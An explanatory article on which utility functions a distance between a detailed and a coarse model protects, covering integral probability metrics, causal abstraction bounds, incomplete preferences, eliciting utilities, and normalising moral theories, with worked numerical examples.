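# Choosing which utility functions a distance between models should protect when the utility is unknown or disputed

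## How a distance between models protects a set of utilities

Decision theory ranks actions by their expected utility and recommends the highest-ranked action. A model of the situation gives each possible outcome of an action a probability, and these probabilities form the action's *outcome distribution*. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number. The action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its outcome's probability.

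People who choose by expected utility often use a simpler model than the best one they have, because the best one is slow or expensive to run. The simpler model gives slightly different probabilities, which slightly change the expected utilities and sometimes change the choice. How much harm a changed choice does depends on the utility function, which is often uncertain or disputed among the people affected.

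Some distances between two outcome distributions equal the largest difference in expected utility over a particular set of utility functions. Anyone who judges a simplified model by such a distance has chosen, knowingly or not, which utility functions the model must give accurate expected values for.

### A detailed model and a coarse one

*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision-maker in an epidemic who can lock down one of ten communities for a fixed period and wants as few infections as possible. A detailed simulator tracks 100 people in each community as they fall ill, recover and become susceptible again. A second simulator, which takes less computation, replaces the ten communities with four composite ones and uses time steps four times as long. The decision-maker can use a few runs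 of it to find which lockdowns are worth testing in the detailed simulator.

Both simulators are causal models, which are sets of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables and chance. An intervention, such as a lockdown, overrides some of the equations. A *causal abstraction* is a coarse causal model paired with a map from the detailed model's states and interventions to those of the coarse model. Here the map groups the ten communities into four composites and turns the lockdown of one community into the lockdown of the composite that contains it.

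A coarse model is an exact abstraction of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the coarse model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) maintain in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level models in science are rarely exact. The ideal gas law, for example, does not describe real gases exactly, but it is still very useful. The practical question is therefore how much error in a coarse model is acceptable, and to whom.

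### The gap and the largest gap

For a fixed action, P is the detailed model's outcome distribution, translated into the coarse model's outcomes, and Q is the coarse model's own outcome distribution. P(u) and Q(u) are the expected values of a utility u under P and Q. The *gap* for u is P(u) − Q(u).

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and three people. Each person values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, so each person's expected utility is the probability of their favoured outcome.

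| Outcome | Detailed model P | Coarse model Q | Gap for the person who values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |

The gaps add up to zero because each model's probabilities add up to one. The coarse model understates the action's value for the first person and overstates it for the other two. The largest gap is 0.10 in absolute value.

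That last step, taking the largest absolute gap over a set of functions, defines an *integral probability metric*. For a set F of functions,

d_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(u) − Q(u)| over all u in F,

or the least upper bound, if F is infinite and no single function attains it. The name comes from Müller, in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions* (1997), who preferred it to the older "probability metrics with a ζ-structure". When the functions in F are utilities, F is the *protected class*.

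### What choosing by the coarse model can cost

Suppose the distance between the two models is at most e for every available action. Pick any utility u in the protected class. Let a be the best action for u according to the detailed model, and b the best according to the coarse one. Someone who chooses b loses P_a(u) − P_b(u), and this splits into three parts:

P_a(u) − P_b(u) = (P_a(u) − Q_a(u)) + (Q_a(u) − Q_b(u)) + (Q_b(u) − P_b(u)).

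The first and third parts are gaps (the third with its sign reversed), so each is at most e. The middle part is zero or negative because b scores highest under the coarse model. The loss is therefore at most 2e. The same argument works for every u in the class, and a bound that holds for the whole class is called *worst-case protection*.

With a second action, the loss can come close to the limit. Suppose this action has probabilities (0.31, 0.41, 0.28) in the detailed model and (0.41, 0.35, 0.24) in the coarse model. The largest gap is again 0.10, so no one should lose more than 0.20. Under the coarse model, the first person prefers the second action, 0.41 to 0.40. In the detailed model, the second action yields 0.31 and the first yields 0.50, so this person loses 0.19. The second person chooses correctly and loses nothing. The third person picks the first action and loses 0.08.

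Each of these people used the coarse model to choose an action by their own utility, and the bound covers each of those choices. It does not help three people who must agree on one action, and it does not cover someone who optimises the wrong utility.

The closest published results concern a single reward. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) prove that the expected reward of an action differs from that of its coarse counterpart by at most the mismatch between the models plus a "reward discrepancy", which covers any distortion of the reward by the map itself. They need the second term because a map that changes the numerical values of the rewards can send the best detailed action to a coarse action that is not the best, even when the abstraction is exact. The three people above don't have this problem, because each assigns an outcome the same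 number in both models. Dyer and colleagues derive the factor of two from this bound on expected reward, by much the same splitting as above.

Dyer and colleagues also use the bound in an algorithm that tries every lockdown in the simulator that needs less compute, discards those whose average reward falls more than a set threshold below the best, and searches among the rest in the other simulator. Their theory calls for a threshold of twice the total error. In the ten-community test, the method accumulated less loss than a search of all ten from the start, provided the threshold was small enough. But the theoretical guarantee requires knowing the error beforehand, which they concede may be unrealistic when both models are black boxes.

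Errors can compound when one choice leads to another. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, study how much a policy that is optimal in an approximate model loses in the true one. They credit Müller with the general treatment, which uses integral probability metrics. They point out that the usual bounds can become infinite when costs have no upper limit, and avoid this by giving less weight to errors in states where large costs are expected. A protected class of utilities needs some limit of this kind for the distance to be informative.

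### Utilities that get protection without being on the list

A distance usually protects more utilities than the ones used to define it. Müller calls the full set the *maximal generator*. It contains every function whose expected values under any two distributions differ by no more than the distance between those distributions. He shows that this set is closed under several operations.

Mixing the utilities on the list cannot produce a gap larger than the largest one already there, because an average of numbers between −0.10 and 0.10 stays in that range. For example, someone who cares equally about A and B, with utilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), has a gap of 0.03, the average of the first two people's gaps. Reversing a utility changes only the sign of its gap, so a person who wants above all to avoid A, with utilities (−1, 0, 0), has a gap of −0.10, the same size as the first person's. Adding a constant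 to every outcome's utility leaves the gap unchanged, because both expected values change equally. Shrinking a utility towards zero shrinks its gap. Müller proves that these operations, together with limits of the functions they produce, give every function in the maximal generator.

The three people's list protects every utility whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. For example, someone might put A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. That utility is half the first person's, minus half the third's, plus a constant of 0.5, and its gap is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. With four outcomes and four such people, the list would not protect all of these utilities, because errors on two outcomes could go in the same direction and add up for someone who liked those two equally.

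A distance that protects the three listed utilities also protects compromises between them and the exact opposite of any one of them. A committee that has agreed to protect the three therefore has no reason to argue over whether to add these.

Multiplying a utility by a positive number multiplies the gap by the same number, so doubling the first person's utility doubles the gap to 0.20. The lecture notes *Integral Probability Metrics* (2025) explain that if dividing a utility outside the class by some number brings it inside, its gap is at most that number times the distance.

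### Three distances and the classes behind them

*On the empirical estimation of integral probability metrics* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2012) lists the classes of functions that generate several standard distances. Three of these classes matter most here, and each comes with a unit of utility.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Its class contains every utility whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1, even if the utility changes sharply between outcomes. In the example, total variation equals 0.10, because with three outcomes it is the same as the three people's distance. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) uses this scale, while both Müller and Sriperumbudur and colleagues use one that gives values twice as large, so the same two models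 are 0.20 apart.

The *1-Wasserstein distance* requires a measure of how far apart outcomes are. It protects utilities that change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between outcomes. Equivalently, it is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. It protects the utilities that can be built from the kernel without exceeding a fixed size. For the usual kernels, these utilities vary smoothly between neighbouring outcomes.

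Many familiar measures are not integral probability metrics. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, probably the best known, is a φ-divergence, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only measure in both families. A modeller can still use inequalities to show that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence limits total variation, and therefore the gaps in expected utility. The 2-Wasserstein distance in the lockdown work is not an integral probability metric either, but Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues chose it over an earlier measure partly because it limits the difference between two expected values.

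### Errors over interventions and errors over utilities

So far the distance has compared two predictions about one action, but an abstraction has to work for many actions. Fitting the coarse model to ordinary observations is not enough for this. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) shows in experiments that simplified models trained only on observations can misjudge the effects of interventions and lead policymakers to worse policies.

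The definition of *abstraction error* therefore compares the models under interventions. For each intervention, it measures the distance between the distribution that results from intervening in the detailed model and then abstracting, and the distribution that results from abstracting first and then intervening. It then combines these distances into a single number. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) gives the current version, which can also cover different background conditions. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) separates the choices a modeller has to make: the distance, the rule for combining distances, and the set of interventions to assess. In its smoking example, a plausible coarse model has an error of about 0.385, while a model with a single state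 has zero error but is useless, because every utility function assigns the same value to all its outcomes.

Researchers have used both the worst case and an average as the rule for combining. Beckers and colleagues make a good case for some averaging. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will not do that. They therefore put a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention and average over those ways, but still take the worst case over the coarse interventions.

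The 2e bound is hard to keep without taking the worst case over actions, because its proof uses the error at two particular actions, the truly best one and the one that looks best, and no one knows in advance which they will be. Ten actions with an average error of 0.02 may include one with an error of 0.20. If that error makes the action look better than it is, the coarse model is likely to recommend it. The same reasoning limits how much an abstraction can merge. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, note that most existing definitions of abstraction break down when several detailed interventions with different effects map to the same coarse one. The distance at least reflects this problem, because two detailed actions within e of the same coarse prediction are within 2e of each other, so merging very different actions increases e.

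The choice between a worst case and an average also arises for utilities, and it is separate from the choice for actions. Each pair of an action and a utility function has its own gap, so one can take the worst case over actions and an average over utilities, do the reverse, or treat both alike. The two choices have different grounds, because probabilities over actions describe what people are likely to do, which a heating engineer can supply, while probabilities over utilities describe which values are likely to be right, or how much each person's values should count.

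Beckers and colleagues come close to this second choice when they decline to fix a distance. They observe that one researcher may not care whether a model gets gender wrong and may set gender's weight to zero, while another may do the same for height. In the grid, each researcher has removed some columns. The 2e proof gives a reason to guard against the worst row, but it holds for any set of columns.

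## What the set of utilities stands for

The columns of that grid are utility functions, and a modeller may have several of them for different reasons. Suppose the outcomes A, B and C are full, partial and no recovery after a treatment. Full recovery has utility 1 and no recovery has utility 0. The protected class contains every utility function that gives partial recovery a value b from 0 to 1.

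The reason for including the utilities in the class doesn't affect the distance between two models. But it does determine whether any one of the utilities is right, and whether it makes sense to give them probabilities.

### Different situations with the same set

A doctor is treating an unconscious patient who has a definite view of how good a partial recovery would be, but the doctor does not know that view. The patient's value of b is the right one, and a prior on utilities is an ordinary estimate, which the doctor could base on what similar patients have chosen. Someone who believes that one moral theory is correct, but is unsure which, is in the same position.

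Now suppose the patient is awake and has no definite view. She prefers a full recovery to a partial one and a partial one to none, but she cannot say what chance of a full recovery would be as good as a certain partial one. Her preferences are *incomplete*. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) describes someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the lottery probably yields coffee, prefers the lottery if it probably yields tea, and is unwilling to name the odds at which the two are equal. No single utility is right for such a person, so a probability of 0.3 for some value of b would be meaningless. The set as a whole can still be wrong, for example if it leaves open a comparison that she would readily settle.

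*Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) cites five experiments as evidence that people can have incomplete preferences even when they do not lack information.

Probabilities do make sense for someone whose preferences waver. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shopper, Hannah, who hesitates between two jackets. One is worth 0.5 to her in either of two moods, and the other is worth 0.9 in the first mood and 0.4 in the second. If her past shopping shows that she is in the first mood at least half the time, the second jacket is worth at least 0.65 on average and she should buy it. If she considered only the less favourable mood, she should buy the first jacket. Each utility is right while she is in the corresponding mood, and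 its probability is how often she is in that mood.

A hospital has a different problem when it must choose one treatment for patients who hold different values of b. Each value is right only for the patients who hold it, not for the hospital. The hospital can count how many patients hold each value, but giving every patient equal weight is a moral choice. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) shows that if a group never goes against a preference that all its members share, then, under a technical condition, each utility in the group's set is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights. The theorem does not fix the weights. If the group settles on particular weights and one utility for each member, its preferences can be complete even when every member's are incomplete.

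Finally, the patient may have filled in a form that puts b at 0.5, but the form may be wrong, for example because she misread the question or a clerk left a default value in place. The value on the form gives a *stated utility*, and the set contains the utilities she might have, given the form. As with the unconscious patient, one of them is right, but the probabilities depend on what errors occur on forms as well as on what patients want. How far the set should extend around the stated value is a separate problem.

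Researchers who compute decisions often treat some of these situations the same way. In *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018) use one kind of set both for stakeholders who cannot reach a consensus and for a single person whose preferences are poorly known, and optimise for the worst case in that set. The computation is the same, but the worst-case utility belongs to an actual person when the set represents a group, and may belong to nobody when it represents one person's possible preferences.

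### Preferences that leave some lotteries unranked

Expected utility theory usually starts from a person's preferences over lotteries and derives a utility function from them. This derivation needs four main axioms. *Completeness* requires that the person can compare any two lotteries. *Transitivity* requires that someone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r. *Independence* requires that mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how the person ranks them. *Continuity* rules out jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly.

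Completeness has had critics from the start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, thought it "very dubious" that the axiom is an appropriate idealisation. Aumann found the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, even as a standard for ideally rational people (both quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

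Aumann dropped the completeness axiom and proved that, under certain conditions, a single utility function still always gives a preferred lottery the higher expected value. His 1964 correction had to strengthen those conditions. But one lottery can have a higher expected value than another without the person preferring it, so we cannot tell from the function which comparisons the person leaves open.

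A set of utilities solves this problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that, for any finite list of outcomes and for many infinite ones, transitive preferences satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a set U of utilities such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when p(u) ≥ q(u) for every u in U.

The person strictly prefers p if, in addition, at least one member of U gives it a higher expected value. If p has the higher expected value under some members and q under others, the person does not rank the two. The preferences are complete only if a single utility can replace the whole set. For infinite lists of outcomes, McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker version of continuity is not enough.

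The three people in the earlier example each value a different outcome. If P and Q are two lotteries and the gaps are 0.10, −0.04 and −0.06, the first person favours P and the other two favour Q. The unanimity rule therefore leaves P and Q unranked, although no gap exceeds 0.10. Bringing P and Q closer together would not help, because the three gaps always add up to zero, so these people can never agree on a ranking of two different lotteries.

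In the patient's set, the gap for a given b is 0.10 − 0.04b, which lies between 0.06 and 0.10. Every member favours P, so P is better. The largest gap is 0.10 for both sets, but only the patient's set ranks the two lotteries, because unanimity requires all the gaps to have the same sign. An integral probability metric measures only the size of the gaps, so it doesn't show this difference.

Being unranked also differs from being equally good. The patient cannot compare a certain partial recovery with a 50% chance of a full one. If she thought them equally good, raising the chance to 51% would make her prefer the gamble. But her set leaves the two options unranked even at 51%, because the utilities with b above 0.51 still favour the partial recovery.

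A ranking can be unanimous in a coarse model and still be wrong. In the earlier example, the coarse model gave the first action probabilities (0.40, 0.34, 0.26) and the second (0.41, 0.35, 0.24). The second action is therefore ahead by 0.01 + 0.01b under every utility in the patient's set. In the detailed model, the first action is ahead under every utility, by 0.19 − 0.11b, which is at least 0.08. The coarse model's error is at most 0.10 for each action, but that is enough to reverse the ranking for the whole set. The same splitting that gave the 2e bound shows that a unanimous ranking in the coarse model is reliable if the margin under every utility exceeds 2e, here 0.20.

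### Why preferences alone do not give a protected class

Dubra and colleagues also work out how far preferences determine the set of utilities. Multiplying a utility in the set by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or including a mixture of utilities already in the set leaves the preferences unchanged.

Doubling a utility doubles the gap it gives between two models without changing any preference. Even a modeller who knows all of someone's preferences therefore needs a normalisation, which fixes the unit of each utility, before choosing a distance. The set's shared preferences can also change while the distance stays the same. This happens when the exact opposite of a utility in the set is added, which removes most of the shared preferences because a utility and its opposite can agree on two lotteries only if both give them equal expected values.

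There is also an objection to using sets of expected utilities for incomplete preferences. Suppose one utility gives three outcomes X, Y and Z the values 1, 0 and 0.4, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0.4. Under both, a coin toss between X and Y is worth 0.5, which is more than getting Z for certain. If one of the utilities is right and a person does not know which, it is sensible for her to prefer the toss, because it is the better bet under either. But if her preferences are incomplete, she prefers the toss to Z while preferring neither X nor Y to Z. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) challenges the independence axiom for incomplete preferences on grounds of this kind. Anyone who accepts the challenge can still use the set when the utility is unknown, but needs another theory for incomplete preferences.

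Some people's choices may not fit any such set. Unanimity is always transitive, because if every member favours p over q and q over r, every member favours p over r. But *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports an experiment in which preferences were both incomplete and intransitive. The paper notes that models allowing both incompleteness and intransitivity are possible in principle, but that nobody has yet put one into the standard form with independence or tested it on data.

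### What evidence can narrow the set

Questions about lotteries can narrow the patient's set quickly if she has a definite view. If she prefers a guaranteed partial recovery to a 50% chance of a full one, b is at least 0.5, and the next question can use a 75% chance. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers leave a range narrower than 0.001.

The same questions are less useful in the other situations. An indecisive patient might settle the comparisons below 20% and above 80% but have no answer in between. Forcing her to choose would give a smaller set of utilities that does not describe her preferences. If two patients answer, one may imply that b is at least 0.5 and the other that it is at most 0.4, and no utility satisfies both. Hu and colleagues point out that one person who wavers can also give answers that no single utility satisfies. And if the form is faulty, repeating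 it may produce the same wrong value each time, so the doctor needs evidence from another source.

Most records of choices contain no lotteries. They show which decision somebody thought best in each case, which can leave out the information needed. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner who must choose one decision rule from a limited collection and apply it to many cases, without knowing how much utility each mistake loses. The *excess loss* is the difference in average utility between the best rule in the collection and the one the learner picks.

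Their example has three clusters of cases. In this version, which uses invented numbers, each cluster contains a third of the cases, and only two rules are available. Rule F makes the right decision in the first two clusters and the wrong one in the third. Rule G does the opposite.

| Cost of a mistake in clusters 1, 2 and 3 | Average loss under F | Average loss under G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
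| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The best decision in every case is the same in both rows, so watching an expert make the best decisions cannot reveal which row is true. Asking which of two decisions is better, one case at a time, cannot reveal it either. More cases do not help, because each new case repeats what the learner already knows. F is right more often, but it has an excess loss of about 0.17 if the first row is true, while G has an excess loss of about 0.53 if the second row is true. Bhatia and colleagues prove that both kinds of evidence can leave a constant excess loss.

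Comparisons across cases supply the missing information. In a *k-comparison*, a person sees k cases together with two lists of decisions for them, and picks the better list. Here the learner could show one case from each cluster and ask whether it is better to be right on the first two or on the third. In the first row, mistakes on the first two would lower utility by 0.4 in total and a mistake on the third would lower it by 0.9, so the person chooses the third and the learner picks G.

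Asking the person to compare two cases at a time would not settle this. The answers would show that a mistake in the third cluster is worse than one in either of the others, but severities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 would produce the same answers, and F would then be the better rule. Asking about more cases at once gives a more precise measure of severity. In the first row, a mistake in the third cluster is worse than four mistakes in the first but less bad than five, so a mistake in the first cluster is between a fifth and a quarter as bad as one in the third.

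Bhatia and colleagues prove that k-comparisons reduce the excess loss at a rate of 1/k, and that no method can do better in general with comparisons of this size. Going from five cases per comparison to fifty cuts the guaranteed bound on that loss by a factor of about ten. But the questions also become harder, because someone comparing two lists of fifty decisions has to weigh all the differences together.

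Whitfill and Slocum (*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, 2025) find the same problem in training language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another improves the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would prefer.

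Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. Five people gave more than 25,000 such answers, and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these answers predicted further ones with about 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. This is good evidence that the answers are consistent, but weaker evidence that they measure utility, because the test used the same kind of answer. The method also assumes that a dollar has the same value at every level of payment, and the payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum set aside disagreement between people by treating the preferences as those of one developer.

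### Two experts who disagree

A government can spend $10 million now on a project that will yield $100 million in a hundred years. It asks two experts for a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. One recommends 1%, which makes the benefit worth about $37 million today, and the other recommends 5%, which makes it worth less than $1 million. Nobody can tell whether one of them is mistaken or whether they want different things for future generations.

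If both experts are estimating one correct rate and their errors are likely to cancel, the government should average the rates. The average is 3%, which makes the benefit worth about $5 million, so the government should reject the project. If one expert is exactly right, and each is equally likely to be that one, the government should average the benefit's values at the two rates. That average is about $19 million, so it should go ahead.

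If the experts instead want different things, giving each equal weight again produces $19 million, but the weight of one half now represents how much each expert's values should count, rather than the probability that the expert is right. A new study of economic growth might change that probability, but it could not show how much the expert's values should count.

An official who trusts both experts and has no settled view between them has incomplete preferences. Those preferences don't rank approving the project against rejecting it, so either choice is consistent with them. One expert may also have misreported their own view, perhaps by repeating a textbook figure. The government should then ask again in a different way before averaging the answers.

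Economists have faced this problem when combining experts' discount rates. In *Gamma Discounting and the Combination of Forecasts*, Freeman and Groom (2010) argue that an influential method proposed by Martin Weitzman in 2001 treats each expert as simply right or wrong. They think it would be better to treat all the experts as wrong to varying degrees and combine their forecasts to reduce the error. In *Positively gamma discounting*, Freeman and Groom (2015) compare two interpretations of Weitzman's survey. If the experts have irreducibly different ethical views, the combined rate can fall quickly for more distant benefits. If they are forecasting, each additional expert provides information about the same quantity, and the combined rate falls much less. The ethical interpretation triples the estimated social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from one more tonne of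 carbon dioxide.

To help tell these interpretations apart, the government could give both experts the same forecast of economic growth and ask for their rates again. If the rates converge, much of the dispute was about facts. If they do not, one of the experts could still be making a moral mistake. But the experts' answers will not settle whether moral questions have correct answers. Someone who thinks they do can keep a probability that each expert is right, while someone who does not has to choose how much weight to give each one.

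Pooling people's answers without recording who gave them and why can make it impossible to tell a disagreement from a mistake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data used to train a preference model. Hidden context includes differences in what people want, thought processes that make them seem irrational, and differences in the criteria they applied.

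A modeller who wants a coarse model of the project can put both experts' utilities in the protected class. The bound on the gap then holds whether one expert is mistaken or the two want different things, and it also covers any weighted average of their utilities. It may not cover the compromise rate of 3%. If the project has a single benefit a hundred years away, the bound does cover that rate, because discounting at 3% is then equivalent to using a weighted average of the two utilities. With benefits at several dates it generally isn't, and the gap at 3% can be larger than the gap for either expert, so the modeller has to add the 3% utility to the class separately.

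## Putting utilities on a common scale

Adding a utility to a protected class requires choosing its scale. Preferences do not determine a utility's zero point or unit, and changing the unit rescales the gap between models.

In the example with three people, the gaps are 0.10, −0.04 and −0.06. Suppose the third person values outcome C at 10 instead of 1. She still makes the same choices, but her gap becomes −0.60. The worst gap rises from 0.10 to 0.60 and now depends on her alone. Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because the average size of the three gaps rises from about 0.07 to about 0.25, and her share of the total rises from 30% to 81%.

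If moving from C to B is worth twice as much to someone as moving from B to A, that remains true whatever unit and zero point we use for their utility. But *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains that decision theorists generally consider it meaningless to compare the sizes of two people's utilities, and that many philosophers think the same about two moral theories. A normalisation makes such comparisons possible, and every integral probability metric has one built in.

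### The unit behind each distance

A short calculation shows which unit each distance uses. If an outcome has probability p under P and q under Q, the gap for u is the sum of (p − q) × u over the outcomes.

If every utility is rescaled to have a range of 1, the largest possible gap in expected utility is the total variation distance. A utility that assigns 1 to each outcome more probable under P and 0 to the rest produces this gap. Here only A is more probable under P, so the distance is the 0.10 found earlier. So no one's expected utility is wrong by more than 10% of the difference between their best and worst outcomes. The third person's 10 no longer matters, because dividing by her range brings her gap back to 0.06.

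Another option is to give every utility the same variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. This average needs probabilities, and Q can supply them. The unit is then one standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Let m be the mean of u under Q. Since the differences p − q add up to zero, subtracting m from u changes nothing, and the gap is the sum of

q × (p/q − 1) × (u − m).

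This is an average under Q of a product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the standard deviation of u multiplied by the square root of the sum of (p − q)²/q. That sum is the *chi-squared divergence*, which also appears in work on rewards that are only correlated with what people want. In the example it is

0.0100/0.40 + 0.0016/0.34 + 0.0036/0.26 ≈ 0.0436,

and its square root is about 0.209. A utility proportional to p/q − 1 reaches this limit. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives A, B and C the values 1.20, −0.56 and −1.11. The three people's own gaps, in standard deviations, are 0.204, 0.084 and 0.137.

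The 0.209 and the 0.10 are in different units, because a utility with a range of 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The larger figure therefore does not mean that the coarse model is worse than the 0.10 indicated.

The 1-Wasserstein distance limits each utility's slope, so its unit depends on how far apart the modeller places the outcomes. Suppose A, B and C are full, partial and no recovery, placed along a line one unit apart. Turning P into Q means moving 0.04 of probability one unit, between A and B, and 0.06 two units, between A and C, so the distance is 0.16. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, expected utility differs between P and Q by exactly this amount. If the modeller instead puts C nine units beyond B, the distance becomes 0.64, because utilities in the class may now differ by up to ten between A and C. The chosen distance between two outcomes therefore limits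 how much their utilities can differ.

| What the utilities have in common | Resulting distance | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Range of at most 1 | Total variation | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation under Q of at most 1 | Square root of the chi-squared divergence | 0.209 |
| Slope of at most 1, with outcomes one unit apart in a row | 1-Wasserstein | 0.16 |

The calculation gives no reason to prefer one unit to another. Philosophers have looked for such a reason while working on how to compare moral theories. Their arguments are about range and variance. The derivation above, not their arguments, provides the link to distances between models.

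### Moral theories without a shared unit

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value across theories. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who will donate either to a malaria charity or to relatives. An impartial theory, with probability 0.4, assigns these options values of 1,000 and 10. A theory that favours family, with probability 0.6, assigns them 40 and 60. Donating to the charity has an expected value of 424, and donating to relatives has 40. But dividing the impartial theory's numbers by 100 leaves its content unchanged, and donating to relatives then has the higher expected value, about 36 compared with 28.

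Makins calls it "swamping" when a theory that is almost certainly false determines the choice because its numbers are so large.

We can try to put two theories on a common scale by giving the same value to something they agree on, but *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows how this can fail. Utilitarianism adds up people's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. In the book's example, utilitarianism counts each person's years of life and prioritarianism counts the square root of each person's years. Under both theories, saving two identical people is exactly twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one person looks like a natural common unit.

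Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years. If the patient is 16, the gain is 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism, so equating the gains makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian units. If the patient is 64, the gains are 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. The ratio is the same under both theories in each case, but the exchange rate changes with the patient's age.

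Makins's own proposal is to ask how strongly the decision-maker would desire each option if a given theory were true. That puts every theory on one person's scale of desire. It may help the lottery winner, but it can't provide a common unit for three people who each have their own desires.

### Equal range, equal variance and equal say

In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. He compared this to an election in which each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Both of the lottery winner's theories would then score the options from 0 to 1, and favoring the relatives would score 0.6 overall, against 0.4 for the alternative.

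In 1970 Amartya Sen criticised the same rule when it was used to compare people, arguing that one could just as fairly set the worst option at 0 and the sum of all the options at 1. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, also calls Lockhart's rule arbitrary, and asks why one should not equalise the distance between the average option and the best one instead. Sepielli's earlier *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) objected that the rule treats theories equally even when a decision matters much more under one theory than under another.

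In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that Lockhart's rule is wrong but deny that every choice of rule is arbitrary. They judge each rule by a *principle of equal say*, which holds that equally probable theories should have equal influence over decisions. The moral parliament, in which theories have delegates, is based on a related idea.

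The principle counts against the alternatives that Sen and Sepielli mention. Suppose one theory values nine of ten options at 1 and the last at 0, while a second values one option at 1 and the other nine at 0. Neither theory should have more influence. But the distance from the average to the best option is 0.1 in the first theory and 0.9 in the second, so equalising this distance, which is Sepielli's alternative, makes the first theory's values nine times as large relative to the second's. Sen's alternative favours the second theory instead.

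Lockhart's rule treats these two theories alike, but it goes wrong with others. Suppose one theory puts five options at 1 and five at 0, while another puts one at 1, eight at 0.5 and one at 0. Both have a range of 1. Of the 45 pairs of options, 25 differ by the full range under the first theory, but only one does under the second. The standard deviations are 0.50 and about 0.22, so scaling to equal variance multiplies the second theory's utilities by about 2.2 relative to the first's.

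In an extreme example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and whose best is ten billion happy lives. She gives 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories are scaled to have the same range over all decisions, lying is as bad under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the utilitarian one. She must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

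They then give two formal arguments. The first starts with a theory that values all options equally and so has no influence on any decision. They represent each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives the options, and measure the straight-line distance from that point to the nearest one whose coordinates are all equal. This distance is √n times the standard deviation of the theory's values, where n is the number of options, so equalising the distance across theories also equalises their variance. For example, a theory that values two options at 4 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1.5 and lies about 2.1 from the nearest point with equal coordinates.

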